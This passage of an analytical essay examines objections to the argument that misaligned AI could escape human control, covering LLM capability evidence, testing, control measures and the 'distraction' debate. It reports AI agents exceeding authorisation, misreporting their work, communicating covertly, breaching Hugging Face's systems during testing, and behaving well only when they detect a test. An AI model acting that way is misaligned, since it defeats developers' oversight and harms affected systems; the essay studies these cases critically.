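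Software around a model can reduce errors too. If three independent attempts each have a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting at each step to complete a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake. This disproves any claim that long chains of model output must fail. But the puzzle divides neatly into small steps, and voting helps little if every attempt makes the same mistake. LeCun might also call such a system a redesign.

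The best recent evidence for his position is in Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026). In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the formula's smooth decline fitted the results better than two alternative curves. One task required models to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each link. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with four links, 20% of the time with eight and 7% with sixteen.

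The models were small or old by 2026 standards, though, and the tasks were artificial. Mittal's projections to longer tasks also need care. They apply the formula to an average reliability of 61% per step and give 42% success after eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%.

It is less clear how errors accumulate in real software work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR had found them to be only a quarter to a sixth as long in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

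Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data cannot establish this. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% chance of failure per hour and the other half 5%. Agents will complete 72.5% of one-hour tasks and about 58% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to drop from 27.5% in the first hour to about 21% in the second, even though it is constant within every task. Zhao's analysis of repeated attempts at the same tasks suggests that failure rates may rise for some models, but this depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

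### Problems the models have not seen

If models could only repeat patterns from their training data, they should fail on new problems. Two especially relevant benchmarks are FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out the rules.

When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Problems in a fixed test can leak into training data, so a high score doesn't rule out some memorisation.

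ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of adapting to something new. People can solve all its environments, while the best AI score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare models and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Both scores date from the same day, so the difference does not reflect progress over time.

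A sceptic can fairly say that the higher score depends heavily on the surrounding software. That matters more for a claim about the model alone than for step 1, which is about AI systems, and people would presumably run a dangerous system with the best software they had. Even the lower score is far too high for a system that can only recite.

### Research without an answer key

Mathematics problems and games usually have a definite answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a scientist's job. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and access to the web. The original authors then marked the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

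One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the authors later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

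The agents recovered from small errors over several days, but did not recognise that the whole project was going badly and start again. One would not expect this kind of failure from LeCun's formula. The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and caught five cases in which their own subagents had misreported results. Of the 11 collaborators who predicted whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, nine expected that they would.

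Two papers are a very small sample. The markers knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and the experiments predate Astra. Still, the study is good evidence that high scores on problems with checkable answers did not come with equally good research judgement, though it doesn't show that next-word prediction is the reason.

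### Where LeCun and Marcus stand

LeCun's current position is broader than the formula. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In the 2024 lecture, he said they lack a model of how the world works, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He also calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large model gets from text.

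The comparison supports the idea that text leaves a lot out, but it measures raw data, and much of what the eye sends to the brain is repetitive. Some of his specific claims are now out of date. For example, the same slides listed mathematics and using search engines and calculators among the things these models were not good for.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training examples and should be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI either. Marcus can be right even if Astra's scores are genuine, because a system can do well on several hard tests without matching people at most cognitive work.

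Neither position denies step 1. The 2024 slides state that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains, and that "We should welcome that not fear it." LeCun objects to one way of reaching that point.

His proposed replacement would predict the consequences of its actions and choose the sequence that best meets its objectives, including permanent "guardrail" objectives for safety. Such a machine would fit step 2 better than any chatbot does. Its guardrails would have the same step 3 problem as the safeguards he defended in 2019.

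### Do the models have goals?

"It has no goals" is a reasonable description of a model that only continues text, but a less convincing one of a system that developers have rewarded for completing tasks and then set to work for days. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues chose experiments, fixed breakdowns and kept revising in order to produce a paper, which is goal-directed behaviour in at least a modest sense.

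The same agents were poor at sticking to a goal. They ignored rules about exploration that they had earlier acknowledged, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. In the rerun, the researchers used software to restart the model if it stopped early. Russell's robot, by contrast, would remove any obstacle to fetching the coffee. Longer training on longer tasks may make systems more persistent, but nobody has shown that it must give them lasting goals of their own.

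The evidence has badly weakened the claims that models can only recombine familiar text and that small errors must ruin any long piece of work. Researchers can still reasonably doubt that current methods will produce good judgement where nobody can score progress quickly, or that they will produce an agent whose goals outlast its instructions. A researcher who doubts the first could name a result that would change their mind, such as an agent-written paper that the original authors would accept.

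## Will developers fix the problems as they arise?

Someone who expects developers to fix the problems can accept that highly capable AI will arrive and pursue goals (steps 1 and 2). They doubt that the wrong goals will survive development (step 3), or that people will fail to notice and stop a dangerous system (step 5). Gates's interviewees gave such replies most often when they rejected the alignment argument, and each reply depends on an assumption that may be false.

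| Reply | Step it disputes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Normal development will solve it | 3 | Developers want to fix the fault, know how, and finish in time |
| Designers will choose good objectives | 3 | They can say what they want, and the system learns that and nothing else |
| Alignment need not be perfect | 3 | The remaining error is small enough to live with |
| We will test it first | 5 | Faults appear in tests, testing is safe, and developers act on the results |
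| People have alignment problems too | 5 | Whatever restrains people will also restrain AI systems |

There is a decent argument that normal development will solve the problem. Software that misunderstands its instructions is a bad product, so a company has a reason to repair it even if nobody there has thought about extinction. But commercial pressure can also make a fault worse, because customers want software that doesn't give up when a job gets hard. OpenAI faced this conflict with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from doing unauthorised things.

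### How close is close enough?

Grace makes the best case that alignment need not be perfect. Everyone can agree that the goals a system learns will never exactly match the goals its designers want it to have, but the risk argument depends on the difference being dangerously large.

In some early warnings, people write out human values for an AI and forget one. If they left out boredom, for example, the system might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace answers that modern systems learn from examples, and a program trained on a huge number of photographs almost never draws a face without a nose. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, the difference between its values and ours, d, may be small, and more examples should make it smaller.

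Grace also names the main exception. Training might accidentally produce a system with very different goals that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its designers want. In that case, d could be almost any size. More examples might not help, because the system could give the right answers to those too. The reply "It need not be perfect" therefore depends on how well developers can detect pretence.

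The comparison with people has a similar limit. Grace points out that even very bad people mostly behave tolerably because doing otherwise isn't in their interests. AI systems with imperfect values might behave for the same reason, though she expects this to work less well for more capable ones. Police, courts and rivals can restrain a criminal partly because he can't make many copies of himself, which an AI system might be able to do.

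### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a more general version of the reply from remarks by public figures. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from misuse.

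Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and give it three premises:

1. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far better than people at virtually everything, could threaten humanity only after several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building the system, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down.
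3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

They conclude that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions at these points. The automated economy is on the list because an AI that relied on people for electricity and chips would have a reason to keep them alive.

Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in the four checkpoints that come after the system exists. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places. But this largely follows from their definition of superintelligence as a system far better than people at virtually everything. A system only somewhat more capable than people might fail at several of these tasks. The six steps don't require superintelligence, so the later checkpoints may be more useful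 than Swoboda and colleagues think.

They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build the system at all, but that decision requires people to recognise the danger and then cooperate. Models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for explaining how a model works can produce plausible but false explanations. Competition also rewards companies for playing down the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, but no leading laboratory paused.

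Several checkpoints are reassuring only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five has a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If there is also a 20% chance that nobody recognises the system as dangerous, so that no one acts at any checkpoint, the chance that all five fail rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21%. A critic who relies on the number of checkpoints has to explain why a single mistake would not disable them all.

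### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much fuller case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people in control throughout. They argue that organisations don't give a new system important decisions until it has worked reliably on less important ones. In their example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

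Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, but call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception. They also rely on ordinary security methods, such as giving a system access only to what its job requires, monitoring it, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore concerns step 5. They think good controls can keep a system safe even if its goals are somewhat wrong.

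Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to have a reason to use these controls. Waymo was cautious with its self-driving cars and leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. These three companies and Tesla, their other example, are a small sample to generalise from, and they themselves give social media as a counterexample. Market pressure did much less to make social media safe, and regulators were slow to act. When a car crashes, people can usually see that the product failed, but researchers still dispute which harms social media has caused.

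Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true risk may be zero and further research could tell us whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements resolved the uncertainty. The example supports doing more research, which Narayanan and Kapoor favor, but it doesn't show that the research can wait, because the astronomers had seven years and knew what to measure.

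AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that society can set such a category of risk aside and that control without alignment is enough. The second disagreement depends heavily on how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. If they are right, supervisors should be able to keep up, but if they are wrong, the controls have to hold against AI that is better at finding their weaknesses than the people who built them.

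### When trial and error works

People have made many dangerous technologies safe by letting them fail and repairing them. This works when people can see the failure, recover from it, and repair it before it does too much damage. Detecting the failure and then stopping or repairing it must take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible.

Aviation meets these conditions well. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them, and resumed flights in March, but two weeks later another one broke up. Investigators then put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it until the metal split, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the cabin. The people on board died, and the first repair was wrong, but the failure was obvious, aviation recovered, and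 operators could ground the fleet while engineers looked for the cause.

The Comet is a good answer to the demand that every safeguard be ready before anything flies. But an aeroplane behaves the same in a test whether or not anyone is watching. Its makers can still run an unrepresentative test, as software developers also do. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that one of the facts it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real use the tool missed two-thirds of cases, and hospitals could find the fault by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients.

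Problems are harder to fix as they arise if the system hides them. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, each test makes its developers more confident without making the system any safer. They might discover its faults only after giving it enough access to do serious damage.

Trial and error can also fail without any deception, if problems spread too fast for anyone to correct them. Nageswaran's *AI does not know what it doesn’t know* applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, which holds that systems with many closely connected parts will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. In the 2008 financial crisis, the failure spread faster than anyone could intervene, through institutions that each complied with the rules. Nageswaran thinks that networks of AI agents have the same weakness. He describes an exercise in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking a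 set of agents and documented 11 breaches, including disclosed medical records and wiped email servers. But the exercise also supports the case for testing, because the researchers found these problems by looking for them.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence for the reply "we will test it first". The company gave up a planned release because internal tests found that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not accurately report what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Anthropic also reported in August that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures it had targeted. This suggests that AI may speed up repairs, though it doesn't show how many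 undiscovered failures remain.

The evidence against the reply comes largely from the tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models gained internet access and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and some 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure.

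Other organisations had similar failures. The blog Live in the Future's *AI Weekly* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had breached three companies' systems since April, and that a further incident had occurred during testing at Meta. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 cybersecurity challenges.

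People who plan to test a system before releasing it assume that they can find its faults safely during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor assumed much the same, since in their example a robot earns trust in minor jobs before anyone gives it a major one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, before they had earned anyone's trust or any customer had bought them.

Developers were also slow to notice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reported that agents had been communicating covertly for months before the July attack. The New Indian Express reported that OpenAI took about two months to fully understand what had happened, and also needed Hugging Face's own disclosure to do so. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research organisation, describes the institute's 2025 exercises simulating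 an urgent loss of control at an AI company. Monitoring and response already lagged well behind what the models could do.

A known precaution would probably have helped. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) relays an account that software for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was not running it during the evaluations. This suggests that the problem has a technical solution, but it weakens the claim that developers will fix problems as they arise, because that claim depends on what companies will do as well as what they know how to do.

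By September the monitoring worked much better. On the 20th, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI meant it to work offline. Mint reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, so D + R was under three hours. This was a smaller incident than the July attack, and one fast response doesn't show that the next will be as fast. OpenAI had also already paused training for two weeks over the earlier incidents, so whatever it fixed then did not prevent another escape. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

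These pauses weaken Swoboda and colleagues' argument that the companies' refusal to pause in 2023 was a reason to doubt that developers would act responsibly when more was at stake. In 2026 a leading company did stop work and withhold a model. But it acted alone, after its own agents had caused trouble, which is easier than getting every competitor to stop before anything has gone wrong.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's second look

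Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have revised their claims more openly than most people on either side of this dispute. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they write that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they say that controlling more capable agents will require new research and that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

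They also argue that the incidents support their expectation of gradual change. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If the ability to hide improves gradually, developers should catch clumsy systems before they face skilful ones, and can learn from the clumsy ones. This is a good argument, but the record contains only the failures that somebody found, so outsiders might be unable to tell whether any systems had successfully concealed their behaviour in a given year.

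Narayanan and Kapoor also have limited confidence in normal policymaking. In slides for a talk, Narayanan sums up society's readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we’re on track" (Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, which is mainly about misuse, he and Kapoor write that they don't expect a smooth transition by default. They want governments to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets, but concede that the US federal government is not known for being good at this kind of work.

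### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes a good result less informative. Detection alone isn't deception, since a model that detects a test may still behave as it would otherwise.

Suppose that 10% of new models have some dangerous tendency, that a test catches 90% of those, and that safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it. The test catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a model that passes has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. If nine in ten dangerous models recognise the test, that chance is about 9%, so passing tells developers little beyond the 10% they started with.

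These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why passing more tests may not mean that models are getting safer. Developers can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from real use, comparing a model's behaviour in the two settings, and looking for signs of deception inside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these are engineering tasks, but that doesn't show that engineers will complete them before the solutions are needed.

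The GPT-6.1 Astra tests caught misbehaviour, including false accounts of what the model had done, so testing is still useful. But they can't establish how much misbehaviour a model would have shown if it were better at judging when to behave.

### "We'll fix it" as a prediction

The claim that developers will fix the problems is a substantive objection to steps 3 and 5. Events support it if companies find faults before outsiders do, the time from detection to shutdown keeps falling, and the same kind of failure stops recurring. They undermine it if victims report the failures first, or if models behave worse in real use than in tests they recognise as tests.

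People who give this reply reflexively usually don't say who will fix the problems, though they may be among the few who could. Someone who expects the field to solve a problem could say which team is working on it, what result would count as success, and whether the company would delay a profitable release until it had that result.

People who warn of the risk can be just as reflexive if they treat every incident as proof that control is impossible. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* examines how far the events of 2026 support that claim. The events show that agents can escape when a company leaves known safeguards switched off, but they don't show that agents would escape if the company used them. Someone who expects control to fail should say which safeguards they think will fail and how capable a system would have to be to defeat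 them.

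## Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

A researcher can accept steps 1 to 5 and still say that the field should spend its time on wrongful arrests, fake videos and the working conditions of people who filter chatbots' outputs. That researcher is making a priority objection and disputes only step 6. Even if correct, the objection is no reason to think that a highly capable AI system would have the goals its designers intended, or that people could stop it if it didn't.

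### The critics in their own words

When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper replied within days. In a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse. They named three present harms that the letter did not address: companies exploiting workers and taking data, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, and wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data.

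Gebru also told Fortune (2023) that talk of machines thinking for themselves lets builders avoid blame: "It's not me that's the problem. It's the tool." The warning is fair, but a company can be fully responsible for something it can't control, as a zoo is for an escaped tiger.

More recently, Gebru (2026), in *Frugal AI*, criticised the attempt to build one giant model for everything, a "machine god". Doctors use OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper to transcribe patient notes, and it sometimes invents text. In one case it turned a harmless remark about a necklace into a claim that a man had killed people with a "terror knife". She also reports that when Meta announced a translation model for 200 languages, potential investors told small African language companies to close. She would rather people built small tools for specific tasks. If all developers did so, nobody would build the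 AI in step 1, so people who fear losing control of AI also have a reason to support her.

A June 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday and concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both present and existential risks, and about the connections between them.

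Some critics combine the priority objection with reasons to doubt the danger. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and added that the focus on existential threats draws attention away from more important things. Her point about values is an objection to step 3, and only her last point is about priorities. Four machine learning researchers also combine the two in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, where they call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and then argue for working on harms that we know are possible. If they are wrong about the likelihood, their argument about priorities becomes much weaker.

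Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) concedes more, accepting that alignment is a major unsolved problem, but it says policymakers and researchers should give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks. This ranking relies on a forecast that AGI is far off. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as a human technician. A year later, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do all the engineering for two research projects, although the resulting papers were poor. Brookings can still defend its priorities, but it needs to update the forecast behind them.

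Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging organisation Signal, makes a moral case that doesn't depend on a forecast. In remarks reproduced in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI already threatens low-wage workers, disabled people and others. She argues that acting only when a threat includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the earlier victims didn't matter. This is a good reason to help those victims now, but a catastrophe would kill them too.

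### The four effects in the Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct these complaints as the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. Its second is that if it does, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from those harms.

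| Claimed effect | What Swoboda and colleagues answer |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More money could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | They are prominent, but probably because they already had money and power. Arguing for self-regulation could distract, but companies in other industries do it too. |
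| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this. Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable". Scaring the public would also invite regulation. |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI when they make laws | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. |

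Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some distraction. Their point about causes is persuasive, since ChatGPT could have increased both investment and fear. Their examples are weaker, because the bill that California's governor vetoed had already taken up legislators' time, and we can't tell from his other decisions what the legislature would have done with that time. They also cite search and funding data that suggest interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, but it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

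One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so readers have a reason to check the examples.

They also give an example of a real trade-off. Cleaning bias and toxic language out of training data may be a priority for someone working on present harms but do nothing to keep an AI system under control. An engineer who does this cleaning has less time to work on control.

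### What happened when people read the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 people in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

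Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

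Headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't reduce ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. Across the groups in the third experiment, people still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

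One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The published p-value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as in the second experiment.

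The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post by someone who takes existential risk seriously, went much further and said that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

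Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* after testing messages on 1,063 people. They found that public concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and they argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public action. If they are right, even people who worry mainly about extinction have a reason to talk about present harms.

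### Legislators, funders and journalists

Hoes and Gilardi measured the opinions of people who had just read a few headlines. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings, a foundation has a limited budget, and a newspaper has one front page. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a small shift among editors or officials could spread. The experiments did not test whether concern about catastrophe displaces other issues within institutions or spreads in this way.

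The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* draws the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments count against the simple claim that talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

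Recent disputes have been about which AI risks get attention. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, criticised US Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI". At the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a talk called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" According to Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating*, an audience member complained that people already knew about the immediate risks she raised, such as chatbot addiction. She replied, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." Someone could check her impression by counting the conference's papers and talks on each subject.

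Landymore also reports the journalist Alex Reisner's complaint that Bengio spoke at the conference about future political misuse of AI but not about the fake videos already affecting public debate. Bengio had written in 2024, however, that threats to democracy and human rights deserved much more attention than they were getting. One omission doesn't show that he thinks present harms are unimportant, let alone that his warnings made anyone else neglect them.

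Bengio says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room". He answers that nobody asks climate campaigners to be quiet so that child labour gets more attention, and that people worried about either kind of AI risk want governments to regulate. The comparison is a little weak, because different ministries usually handle climate change and child labour, while a single AI bill may have to cover both bias and loss of control. His point about regulation is stronger, since some of the same rules could help with both.

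Present harms and catastrophe may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. On this view, some work on present harms also helps prevent catastrophe, although fixing a biased hiring tool would probably not make a more capable system easier to shut down.

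Brookings reports that international AI meetings focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, and that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. This shift offers a partial test of whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. If it did, those harms should have received more attention after the shift. Governments' interests also changed for other reasons, so a researcher would need to compare several countries or committees before drawing a conclusion.

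### The Argument from Human Frailty

Some critics say that the danger comes from people, who believe hype, cut corners or misuse powerful tools. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty, and it runs as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as ignorance, carelessness or malice.
2. We can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
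3. We already have other good reasons to do that.
4. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which AI takes over.

The conclusion disputes step 6, or at least what the work in step 6 should be. The argument can also support an objection to step 5, if better rules and habits would make people notice a dangerous system in time. It doesn't remove the problem in step 3, because its supporters' example of a system that does what people told it to do, rather than what they *should* have told it to do, is one form of the alignment problem.

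Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first claim, that the bad results of technology come from human failings. Several researchers might each act sensibly and still make discoveries that are dangerous only in combination. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if every bad result counts as a human failing, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

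The inference to the conclusion is even weaker, because people may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring software before the Hugging Face attack was a human failing, but to build such software, somebody first had to take seriously the possibility that agents would act without authorisation.

### Are the warnings marketing?

A separate charge is that AI companies warn of catastrophe to make their products look powerful. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport calls them "doom trolling" and, in *Dear AI Companies*, asks the companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products. This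 charge concerns the companies' motives, so it does not bear on any of the six steps and needs separate evidence.

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a document describing the model's abilities and failures. The document included a story in which GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a test meant to keep computers out. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI didn't mention the prompts and interventions of the people running the experiment. Even Brookings, which considers AGI remote, later repeated the story as an example of deception and said the researchers had given the model no guidance. The omission is a good reason to distrust the story as evidence, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI left the details out.

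Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 dealt with proven harms, but that by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating warnings of extinction. She praised the industry's voluntary rules in the same speech, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. These events could reflect a deliberate strategy, or politicians reacting to ChatGPT. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives each saw that talk of extinction worked than that they secretly agreed to use it.

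Both sides cite the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies played down the dangers of their products, so Swoboda and colleagues find it odd to suppose that AI companies would exaggerate theirs. Kayser-Bril takes the same contrast as a sign that AI companies have found a new strategy. The history of tobacco doesn't show which of them is right. Internal messages showing that executives did not believe their own warnings would be much better evidence.

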